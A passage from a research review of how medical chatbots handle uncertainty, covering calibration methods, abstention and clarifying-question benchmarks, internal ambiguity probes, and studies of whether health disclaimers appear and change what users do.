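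A model's confidence can also be estimated from the probability it assigns to each word or letter as it writes. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared these probabilities with the models' stated confidence on 2,487 US exam questions. The probabilities had better Brier scores in every model, though for GPT-4o the score improved only from 0.10 to 0.09. Many developers cannot use this method because OpenAI does not release these probabilities for its reasoning models.

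Models' stated confidence is probably most reliable on exam questions. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no link between models' certainty and their accuracy when they explained radiology reports to patients, with a correlation of at most 0.124. Those models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Larger models are not always better calibrated. Boie and colleagues found the full GPT-5 better calibrated than its two smaller versions, but *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger models answered questions about medical images more accurately without being better calibrated.

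A developer can also run the same question several times and treat disagreement as a sign that the answer may be unreliable. This fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All eight agreed on 59% of the MedQA exam questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of expert questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Stronger models make fewer such errors, but *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by agreement and found that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were also overconfident.

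Wang and colleagues therefore test unanimous answers with a system that searches for evidence against them, shows it to the model and asks again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the question set, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. So a changed answer is a useful warning, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

They also show how to set a cut-off with a guarantee. The developer chooses a tolerable error rate, say 15%, and tries a range of cut-offs on questions with known answers. A cut-off passes only if it lets through so few errors that luck is an unlikely explanation. The system then uses the passing cut-off that answers the most questions. On the unanimous MedQA questions, it answered 55% and got 9.0% of those wrong. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the ones the developer used, so a cut-off based on exam questions would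 not carry over to questions from worried people. The method also treats all errors equally, including a missed bleed and the wrong name for a rash.

Conformal prediction instead produces a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, usually 90%. The developer takes questions with known answers, records the probability the model gave each right answer, and finds the threshold that 90% of those probabilities meet. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose probability meets that threshold. A set with more than one answer indicates that the model is uncertain.

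In triage, a 90% set can leave out the diagnosis that matters most. Suppose the cutoff for including a diagnosis comes out at 15%, and the model gives a headache a 70% chance of being tension-type, 20% of being migraine and 10% of being a bleed. The set then includes tension-type headache and migraine but not the bleed, even though the bleed's probability is five times the escalation threshold. A developer would need a separate check for dangerous possibilities, however unlikely they are.

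### Why confidence does not reveal a missing fact

A model can be well calibrated on complete questions and still fail to detect when something is missing. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly and reported an average confidence of 80.9%, which is good calibration. The researchers then replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time. GPT-4o chose it most often, at 38.2%.

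GPT-5's average confidence did fall, to 69.1%, when the researchers removed the right option. Warnings had less effect. When the researchers kept the right option but added a note that the information might be insufficient, average confidence was still 79.8%. The removal test has a weakness, because it left all the patient's details in place, and a sensible student might well pick the next best answer.

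*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic problem by removing clinical details from the questions. Human annotators agreed that declining to answer was medically appropriate in 77.6% of the altered cases they reviewed, but the models declined in only 13% of those cases. When the models did decline, the annotators agreed with them 71% of the time, so the main fault was answering too readily. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little. Giving the models an explicit option to decline raised their measured uncertainty far more than removing the details did, which suggests that they seldom decline unless given the option.

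The same habit appears in triage advice. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) uses real exchanges between patients and clinicians, which GPT-5.5 rewrote as messages that reveal the facts in up to three stages. Human reviewers checked the cases that GPT-5.5 flagged. Each stage has one correct action: ask for more information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care. Eleven models wrote free-text replies to 269 stages, and GPT-5.5 sorted each reply into one of the four actions.

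When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so in 19.0% of replies. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit before they had the facts to choose one. They were much better at recognising urgent cases, getting 72.9% right without the instruction and 75.8% with it. Signs of danger are often present in the message, but to ask for a missing fact, a model has to identify what the message leaves out.

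Models that made fewer errors of one kind often made more of another. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in only 9.8% of urgent cases, but it recommended a professional in 56.9% of cases where that was wrong or premature. Gemini Pro recommended a professional in only 14.6% of such cases, but it failed to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the cases that needed it.

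An example from Hua and colleagues shows a reply that asks its questions too late. A user writes, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 starts with self-care, then gives long lists of reasons to call 911 and harmless causes, and only at the end asks whether the room is spinning and whether the person can walk steadily. All of this is relevant, but a dizzy person has to read to the bottom to find out what the assistant needs to know. Hua and colleagues would have the assistant ask for the deciding facts and add only brief safety precautions.

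The true rate of asking may be somewhat higher than these figures suggest. The researchers limited replies to 300 tokens (about 225 words), which may have affected 14.3% of replies without the instruction and 4.0% with it, and a question at the end would be cut off first. Sorting a mixed reply into one action also takes judgment. In a check of 120 replies, one human reviewer agreed with GPT-5.5's sorting 95% of the time and another 85%. Neither problem is large enough to explain why two-thirds of the replies with the instruction failed to ask.

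### Asking separately whether anything is missing

A separate classifier can make the decision before the main model writes a reply. One such classifier, Jev from TypeSafe AI, doesn't write text but returns probabilities for options the developer has defined. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with four general-purpose models on 135 stages from CARE-Bench. Each model had to give probabilities for the four actions, and the most probable action counted as its choice.

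| Model | Recognised a need to ask (of 37) | Recognised urgent cases (of 26) | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 3 | 22 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 3 | 22 | 0.630 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 24 | 0.793 |
| GPT Luna | 4 | 25 | 0.667 |
| GPT Sol | 10 | 26 | 0.632 |

With four options, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between each option's forecast probability and the outcome, so giving each option equal probability scores 0.75. Jev had the best Brier score but recognised only 3 of the 37 stages where it should have asked. Calibration error was even less informative, because a forecast that ignored the patient and always repeated the mix of actions in an earlier set of cases had an error of 0.009, while the five models ranged from 0.133 to 0.317.

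The researchers then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about whether there was enough information to recommend care without asking anything first. Jev now called for a question at 36 of the 37 stages that needed one, but also at 54 of the 98 that did not. One possible reason for the increase is that Jev no longer had to choose between "ask" and three kinds of care.

Whether 54 unnecessary questions are too many depends on how bad they are compared with skipping needed ones. In the four-way choice, Jev made only one unnecessary call for a question, so the separate check added 33 needed questions and 53 unneeded ones, or 1.6 unneeded for each needed one. The check is worth using if skipping a needed question is at least 1.6 times as bad as asking an unneeded one. For most symptoms it surely is, since an unneeded question takes a few seconds and a skipped one can leave wrong advice uncorrected.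 But an assistant that asks about everything will lose some users before it gives any advice, so a developer may prefer a stricter cut-off. You and colleagues used other cases to choose a cut-off that would keep unnecessary questions to 10%. With it, the check called for a question in 26 of the 37 test cases that needed one and in 15 of the 98 that didn't, which is 15%.

Rephrasing the yes-or-no question changed 15 to 17 of the 135 decisions, depending on the answer format. The answer options also mattered. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians have rated, Jev identified 85.6% of the cases where the need for emergency care depended on an unstated fact, but there the matching option allowed conditional advice. The study is small, with 62 cases in the main test, and the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or down, so the same models might identify more gaps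 with more reasoning. The researchers tested the separate question only on Jev. Each call took about 0.4 seconds, and a thousand calls cost about two cents, so a developer could run several such questions for every message.

### Reading ambiguity from inside the model

In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect vague questions from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which here means uncertainty that comes from the question rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

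They took clear questions from three sets of medical exam questions, MedQA, MedMCQA and MedExQA, and had GPT-4o make each one vague by leaving out details, using broader words or adding a mild contradiction. They fed both versions to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. At some layers, the activations for clear and vague questions formed separate clusters.

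The probe separates the clusters by multiplying each activation by a learned weight, adding up the results, and converting the total to a score between 0 (clear) and 1 (ambiguous). If the score is above 0.5, the assistant asks for clarification. The model itself needs no retraining. The whole process took just over a second per question, compared with 10 to 35 seconds for methods that generate several answers.

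Given one vague and one clear question at random, the probe scored the vague one higher between 89% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. The lowest figures came from MedExQA, which the researchers had kept out of training. The strongest rival method, asking the model directly to judge the question, scored between 44% and 83%. To measure the effect on answers, the researchers replaced each vague question the probe flagged with the clear original, as if the user had clarified it. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points.

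These results probably overstate how well the probe would work for real users. GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague. Real users also rarely answer a clarifying question with every relevant detail in perfect order. Developers who use a commercial model through its public interface cannot use the probe, because they cannot see the model's activations.

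Liu and colleagues' own example shows a more basic limit. A user asks Llama-3.1-8B how to treat a red, itchy rash on the arm. The probe gives a score of 0.82, and the assistant asks about age, how long the rash has lasted, other symptoms, medical history, current medicines and recent exposures. The user replies that the rash appeared yesterday after they tried a new scented lotion, that it isn't painful or spreading, and that they have no swelling or fever. The score drops to 0.39, and the assistant suggests hydrocortisone cream and, for severe itching, an antihistamine such as diphenhydramine.

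The lotion makes an allergic reaction likely, and the cream is reasonable advice. But the user never gave their age, medical history or current medicines, all of which affect whether diphenhydramine is safe. The researchers acknowledge that the probe measures only how a question is worded. A clear, detailed message gets a low score even when the deciding fact is missing, so before suggesting a medicine, an assistant still needs a separate check for the facts that determine whether it is safe.

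## Disclaimers: how often they appear and whether people heed them

A disclaimer is the easiest fallback to implement, because a developer can put the same line under every reply without having to detect when it is needed. It takes almost no time to read, but it protects people only if it changes what they do next.

### Three kinds of disclaimer

The simplest disclaimer is a fixed notice on the screen, such as a line below the text box warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. The person with the headache can see it before typing anything, so it could lead them to trust the chatbot a little less in general, or to ring a nurse line instead. It can't help them decide which replies to doubt, because it is the same for every reply.

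A model can also put a disclaimer in its answer, such as "I'm an AI, not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice." People see it while they are deciding what to do, so it could prompt them to check the advice before acting on it. But they still have to work out what to check, and they will probably pay less attention to the disclaimer if every answer includes one.

In a warning about the specific case, the assistant says what it doesn't know and why that matters: "You haven't said which medicines you take. If one is a blood thinner, ibuprofen could cause serious bleeding, so ask a pharmacist before you take any." This could prevent one specific mistake, and someone who takes no blood thinner can see that it doesn't apply to them. It is also the hardest kind of warning to produce, because the model first has to detect that the user hasn't named their medicines.

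### How often models say they are not doctors

Disclaimers inside answers have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models that five companies released between 2022 and 2025. They used 500 medical questions based on common web searches and a total of 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. They submitted each question and image three times and searched the replies for statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. For the medical questions, 26.3% of the 2022 model's answers included such a statement, compared with 0.97% of the 2025 models' answers.

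The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it depends heavily on the topic.

| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | All models, 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test and laboratory results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medicine safety and interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Mental health accounts for about three-fifths of GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall disclaimer rate. Its rate on the other four topics averaged under 13%, so the fall since then is smaller for most medical questions than the overall fall. For questions about medicines, the rate was already very low. None of the four 2025 models gave any disclaimers on questions about medicines, emergencies or test results, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none on any topic.

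The fall for images is also smaller than the headline figure. The paper gives an average of 19.6% for 2023 models and 1.05% for 2025 models, but also reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. The decline is clearest in OpenAI's models. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o included a disclaimer for 11.7% of mammograms, the August version for 1.7%, and the November version for none.

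Sharma and colleagues ran all their tests between February and April 2025, so the years refer to when companies released the models. They accessed the models through programming interfaces, which leave out any notice an app shows on screen. An answer they counted as having no disclaimer might therefore have appeared in an app with a fixed notice below it.

The reason for the decline is not public. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, an MIT Technology Review article, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, suggests that companies may be trying to win trust as they compete for users. A more charitable explanation is that the models improved and needed fewer caveats. Sharma and colleagues found that models that diagnosed images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64). But newer models tend to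 be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so the correlation can't show that one caused the other.

Rare disclaimers could still be useful if they marked the riskier cases, and for images they did so to some extent. GPT-4 Turbo gave disclaimers for 34% of all mammograms but for 52% of those most suspicious for cancer. For written questions, however, answers about emergencies had disclaimers only a third as often as answers about symptoms and treatment. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared how often answers to ten invented eye cases included a disclaimer with how often they were potentially harmful. For DeepSeek R1, the two were almost uncorrelated, so disclaimers would have been little help to users in spotting potentially harmful answers.

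### Why nearly every answer can still mention a doctor

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, seems to show the opposite. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025 on 227 messages that real patients had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms lasted or got worse. Fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

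The two studies count different things. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements about the model's limits and deliberately left out advice such as "consult your physician". Reis put disclaimers and referrals on one five-level scale and gave each answer the highest level it reached, so a referral hides any disclaimer beside it. Some invented replies show how the schemes differ:

| Reply | Sharma and colleagues | Reis |
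| --- | --- | --- |
| "Try resting at home." | No disclaimer | 1: no disclaimer |
| "I'm not a doctor, but try resting at home." | Disclaimer | 2: general disclaimer |
| "See a doctor if the pain gets worse." | No disclaimer | 3: differentiated referral |
| "Make an appointment with your GP." | No disclaimer | 4: explicit referral |
| "I'm not a doctor, but go to the emergency department now." | Disclaimer | 5: urgent referral |

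Grok 3, which appears in both studies, gave no disclaimers in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second contained an explicit or urgent referral. A model can evidently omit disclaimers and still almost always tell users to see a doctor.

The questions differed too. Reis began with 1,000 messages and kept only those from people who had undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen anyone about them. A referral is an obvious suggestion for such people. The other study also included questions about drug interactions and laboratory results, where a referral is less obvious. So the 97% is weak evidence of how often a model refers someone who is already under treatment and wants to change a medicine.

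Referrals can become as routine as disclaimers. Two human raters judged that 77 of the 227 messages were suitable for self-care or could wait. The counts in the paper imply that GPT-4o, Claude and Grok each told at least 51 of these 77 people to see a professional. The models were more selective with urgent referrals, and only 15 of those 213 referrals went to low-urgency cases.

GPT-4o assigned the levels for all the answers, including its own, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample was moderate to substantial. Grading errors could shift some answers between neighbouring levels, but they could hardly account for a referral rate of 97%. A bigger limitation of both studies is their age, because the companies have since replaced the models tested.

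### Where Google put its health warning

Users may not see a disclaimer even when there is one. In February 2026 the Guardian reported on the health warnings in Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results. According to the version published in the Irish Examiner, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Google showed no disclaimer with the first part of a medical summary. Users saw one only if they clicked "Show more" and read to the end, where it appeared in smaller, lighter type. It stated that the summary was for information only, that AI responses may include mistakes, and that people should consult a professional for advice or a diagnosis.

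Google did not deny any of this. A spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that the summaries don't encourage people to seek professional advice, because they often mention seeking medical attention in the text itself, "when appropriate". The Guardian was looking for disclaimers while Google was pointing to referrals, which is the same disagreement as between the two studies. Neither Google nor the Guardian gave figures for how often the summaries contain a referral, so Google's reply is hard to assess. Google has since removed AI Overviews for some medical searches.

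Critics in the article want the warning at the top, in type as large as the rest. That would get people to notice it, which is only the first step in getting them to act on it. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested different positions in a survey of 52 people, who rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

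This is weak evidence. The survey was small, and people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when the paragraph had no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it had a bold one. The first rating can't reflect a real influence, so the second may not mean much either. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in what it said.

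### What people do after a disclaimer

People find it hard to tell good medical answers from bad ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 300 people evaluate answers from doctors and from a language model (*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 2025). Physicians had already sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. An earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), reports that participants rated the inaccurate AI answers 4.06 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average and the doctors' answers 3.85, which was not a significant difference. Current models make fewer mistakes than the one in this study, but their mistakes are probably no easier to spot when the prose is fluent.

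The best evidence that a disclaimer can help predates ChatGPT. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people each read four questions about medicines aloud to a simulated voice assistant. All four answers were harmful in the circumstances. In one, the speaker was taking a blood thinner and had a headache, and the assistant listed aspirin and other over-the-counter painkillers that raise the risk of bleeding. In half the trials, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". The researchers then asked people what they would do.

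People said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without it (6%). In the other 70% of trials with the disclaimer, people still planned to do something else. Across all 128 trials, people said they would follow the harmful advice in 42%. The paper reports no effect of the disclaimer on that choice.

How well the assistant seemed to listen did affect whether people said they would follow its advice. Before each answer, the assistant repeated the question back, either accurately or in a garbled form. People said they would follow the advice in 33 of 64 trials after an accurate repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one, though the advice was equally harmful in both cases. Today's chatbots rarely garble a question, so a disclaimer nearly always has to overcome the reassurance people get from seeming to be understood.

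The interviews suggest why people react so differently to the same disclaimer. Some liked it because they associated it with real companies, which made the assistant seem more credible. One dismissed it as the company protecting itself, and another said it stated the obvious, since nobody expects a voice assistant to be a doctor. Several said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. One participant wrongly remembered the assistant saying "consult your doctor". The disclaimer worked for that person because they heard it as a referral, so it would be simpler for the assistant to give a referral.

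In this experiment, people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to say they would contact a health professional. Reis cites this stated intention as actual contact. The question about their plans came straight after a voice message that they could not skim and that included the word "doctor". A line of text below a chat window would probably have less effect.

Later experiments with written text give little reason for optimism about disclaimers. Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025), in *Always Check Important Information!*, ran three experiments on how disclaimers affect people's views of AI-generated scientific texts. Reis summarises the work as suggesting that disclaimers alone may do very little. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. For the seven answers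 with a disclaimer, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% to 88.7%, but 87.8% said the same after an inaccurate answer about chest pain that had no disclaimer.

That comparison can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because the exchanges also differed in illness, accuracy and tone, the wording of the disclaimers varied, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. The study does show how much the content of the advice matters. On a seven-point scale, people trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice, so they often noticed that something was wrong. But when the chatbot told someone who had a headache with visual disturbance that the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration, 35.7% of people agreed that the advice was accurate.

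Evidence is mixed on a related measure, telling people that a text comes from an AI. Reis cites research in which people were more critical of medical advice labelled as AI-generated than of identical advice from a human expert. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that such labels left messages just as persuasive, though these were not health messages. People may rate a text lower because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it. Such labels add little to chatbots, because someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that an AI will answer.

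### Saying "I'm not sure"

A model can also flag a particular answer as uncertain. This gives the user more information than a general disclaimer, because the flag appears on only some answers.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether people heed expressions of doubt, using 404 participants and eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one group, half of these answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems...". In another, half expressed it impersonally, as in "There is uncertainty, but it seems...". The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. All participants could look things up elsewhere.

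| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. The gain came mainly from questions the AI had got wrong, and people did no worse on the ones it had got right. The effects of impersonal doubt were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. People were more likely to attribute impersonal doubt to a hard question or conflicting evidence, and first-person doubt to the system's own limits.

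The doubt seems to have made people more careful in general. People in the first-person group got 75.7% right when the answer expressed doubt and 73.6% when it didn't, both well above the 63.9% in the group that never saw doubt expressed. They also searched the internet more often when the answer expressed doubt, in 34.1% of cases compared with 23.0% when it didn't.

Even so, participants gave the AI's wrong answer 48% of the time when it came with a warning that the AI was not sure. The group with no AI did slightly better than any other, probably because 92.9% of their answers drew on an internet search, compared with 19.1% in the group that saw the AI's answers without any expression of uncertainty. The AI in the study was right only half the time, which is much worse than current models, so this result does not mean that people are better off without AI. It does suggest that wrong answers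 do harm partly because people stop searching for information themselves.

First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the system. They rated their keenness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, against 3.25 in the group that saw no doubt. A company competing for users therefore has a reason to leave out such doubt, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models systematically fail to convey how uncertain they are.

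Showing uncertainty in a graphic worked less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, with 192 people and answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were again wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display. The others saw a bar for the whole answer, a diagram that scored each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% with no display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one.

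Two of the displays had effects that a developer would not want. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time against 67.4%. People who saw the diagram clicked on a source for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no display, and ran fewer searches of their own. One of them said there was no need to check because the tool had summarised the key information. A detailed display of uncertainty can apparently make people think the checking has already been done.

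The displays may also have failed because the model's estimates were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues did not choose answers based on how good their uncertainty scores were, and they note that models are often overconfident even when wrong. But the doubt expressed in Kim's study was random, and it still helped even though it was no better a guide to which answers were wrong. A plain sentence that comes with the answer may be easier to act on than a chart.

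How a chatbot presents itself may matter more than these warnings. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) studied ASHAs, community health workers in India, using several versions of a chatbot. In clear-cut cases, they followed 84.7% of its correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. With a version called Health-Dept-Bot, they followed 90.5% of the correct answers but only 9.1% of the incorrect ones, and the researchers think its interface helped by slowing them down. If this result holds up in larger tests, it is a far bigger improvement than disclaimers have produced. But health workers know more medicine than most users, who may not know enough to question an answer even if they read it slowly.

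None of these experiments measured what people later did about their own health, such as whether they called a doctor, took a painkiller or went to hospital. Participants rated texts, answered set questions or said what they would do in an imaginary situation. Most of the experiments also lasted a single session, so they could not show how disclaimers affect someone who has already seen a few hundred of them.

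### What a disclaimer does for the company

Disclaimers also have legal uses, such as limiting liability, which helps explain why so many are vague. If someone is harmed after following a chatbot's advice, the company can argue that it told them not to rely on that advice. Bickmore and colleagues took the wording for their experiment from a template for legal disclaimers on medical websites, which gives some support to the participant who thought the company was protecting itself.

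It is unclear how well disclaimers protect a company. Reis says it is unresolved how responsibility for harm divides among developers, institutions and users, and warns that inconsistent disclaimers may expose both developers and users to liability. The position is more settled for doctors, who remain liable for what happens to their patients whether or not an AI informed the decision. A clinician who acts on a chatbot's summary therefore can't use the chatbot's disclaimer as a defence.

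Disclaimers are also used to state that a product is not for diagnosis or treatment. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, and medical devices have to meet safety requirements that ordinary software does not. Saying that a chatbot only provides general information describes a purpose that would keep it outside those rules. The statement doesn't change what the chatbot writes, and Reis and Sharma and colleagues both cite research showing that general-purpose models readily produce the kind of advice a medical device would give. A regulator could therefore consider what the model does as well as what the company says about it, but Reis finds that comprehensive rules for these models are still largely absent.

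The disclaimer "I'm not a doctor" also corrects the more basic misunderstanding that a licensed clinician is answering. This could matter for a chatbot with a human name and a bedside manner, even if most ChatGPT users already know they aren't talking to a clinician.

The legal and protective purposes call for different wording. A company that wants to limit liability wants a disclaimer that covers every possible error and appears every time, which can work even if few people read it. To protect the person with the headache, the assistant has to warn specifically about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and only when that warning is relevant. Sharma and colleagues want a compulsory disclaimer in every medical answer, with wording that adapts to how serious the case is. The experiments support the adaptive wording more than the compulsory disclaimer. A developer can keep a fixed notice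 on the screen for legal reasons with little downside for users, as long as nobody treats it as the safeguard.

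## Clarifying questions: what to ask and when to stop

When an assistant warns a user with a headache about blood thinners, the user has to work out whether the warning applies to them. The assistant can instead ask which medicines they take and tailor its advice to the answer. But every question delays the advice, and the user may misunderstand the question or leave without replying, so the assistant has to pick the few questions worth asking.

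### Which questions are worth asking

A question is useful if its answer could change the advice. "Which medicines do you take?" is useful if the person is about to take ibuprofen. Doctors taking a history also ask many questions that don't meet this test, such as how the pain affects someone's work, because they may want a full record or a baseline for the next visit. A chatbot deciding whether someone should go to hospital tonight mostly needs neither. Other questions only prolong the chat, such as "Would you like to hear about the different types of headache?"

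Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headache has a 3% chance of being an emergency and that the threshold for escalation is 2%. If the assistant asks nothing, it should send the person to hospital. How much an answer changes the 3% depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how common the answer is among people with an emergency divided by how common it is among people without one. Multiplying the odds of an emergency by this ratio gives the new odds. A 3% chance means odds of 3 to 97, or 0.031. An answer with a ratio of 0.2 lowers the odds to 0.006, a chance of 0.6%, so the person can stay at home. A ratio of 0.8 lowers the chance only to 2.4%, so they should still go to hospital.

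| | Useful question | Weak question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with an emergency who give the reassuring answer | 18% | 72% |
| People without one who give the reassuring answer | 90% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of the reassuring answer | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of an emergency after the reassuring answer | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Chance of an emergency after the worrying answer | 20% | 8% |
| Advice | Depends on the answer | Go to hospital either way |

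The weak question has no value on its own, because the person should go to hospital whatever they reply. A developer can calculate the value of the useful question. Among 1,000 such users, 30 have an emergency. Asking spares 873 people a needless trip, but about 5 of the 30 give the reassuring answer and stay at home. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, as a 2% threshold implies, those misses do as much harm as about 265 needless trips. The net gain is equivalent to avoiding about 608 needless trips, or 0.6 per user, so the question is worth asking unless asking it harms the average user more than 0.6 of a needless trip would.

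Weak questions can add up. Two independent answers, each with a ratio of 0.8, would lower the chance from 3% to 1.9%, just under the threshold. But answers to similar questions are rarely independent. Someone who rates their pain as mild will probably also say that it doesn't stop them working, so asking the second question adds little.

### Red flags come before questions

If the person has already mentioned a red flag, the assistant should send them to care first and ask questions afterwards. In the example, someone who says the pain peaked within seconds has a 20% chance of an emergency. A strongly reassuring answer to the next question, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2, would lower that to about 5%, so the advice would be the same and the person would have lost time. More reassuring answers could bring the chance below 2%, but someone with a bleed in the brain may not have time for more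 questions.

The rule works only for signs that need urgent care whatever else is true. Some published lists of red flags are much broader. By the Danish Headache Society's figures, only about 3% of emergency headache patients with red flags have a secondary cause, so a good question can still change the advice.

After telling someone to call 999, the assistant can ask whether anyone is with them, when the pain began and which medicines they take. The answers may help the ambulance crew, but the person should call before answering.

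Research systems don't always follow this order. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of a Google symptom chatbot on users of the Fitbit app. The instructions for the versions that interviewed users allowed up to two questions per turn for about six turns. They placed any recommendation to seek immediate care at the end, after a list of possible diagnoses. Someone with a sudden, extreme headache could have answered a dozen questions before reaching that recommendation, although the model may sometimes have recommended care earlier than instructed.

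In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients described their symptoms to a chatbot called AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit, while a human supervisor watched. The supervisor was instructed to interrupt if there was an immediate concern about harm, if the chat seriously distressed the patient or if the conversation could lead to clinical harm. A consumer chatbot has no supervisor, so it would have to check for red flags itself after every message.

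### How well models choose their questions

Early models did worse when they could ask questions. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gave models such as GPT-4 only a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and let them ask a simulated patient for more information before answering a multiple-choice question. The models never asked unless they were explicitly given the option, and giving it to them lowered accuracy by 11.3% compared with answering immediately from the same facts. The main difficulty was deciding when to ask. Having the models reason about their confidence, and averaging several such judgments, improved accuracy by 22.3%, but they still scored 10.3% lower than when they had all the facts at the start.

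Those models are obsolete, but newer ones still tend to answer too soon. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the facts of 1,035 cases over several turns. The accuracy of the models' first answers improved by up to 62.6% when the request for a diagnosis came in a later turn. Users tend to open with their request, so developers can't count on this order, but a separate program could collect the missing facts before the answering model sees the request.

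Models also ask less targeted questions than doctors do. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) compared language models with resident physicians on 60 difficult cases, giving both up to 20 turns with the same simulated patient. The residents diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly and the models 27%, and the residents used 40% fewer turns. The residents asked questions that separated one disease from another, such as whether the patient became breathless when lying flat, which points towards heart failure. The models relied on general screening questions, and misleading answers from patients easily sidetracked them.

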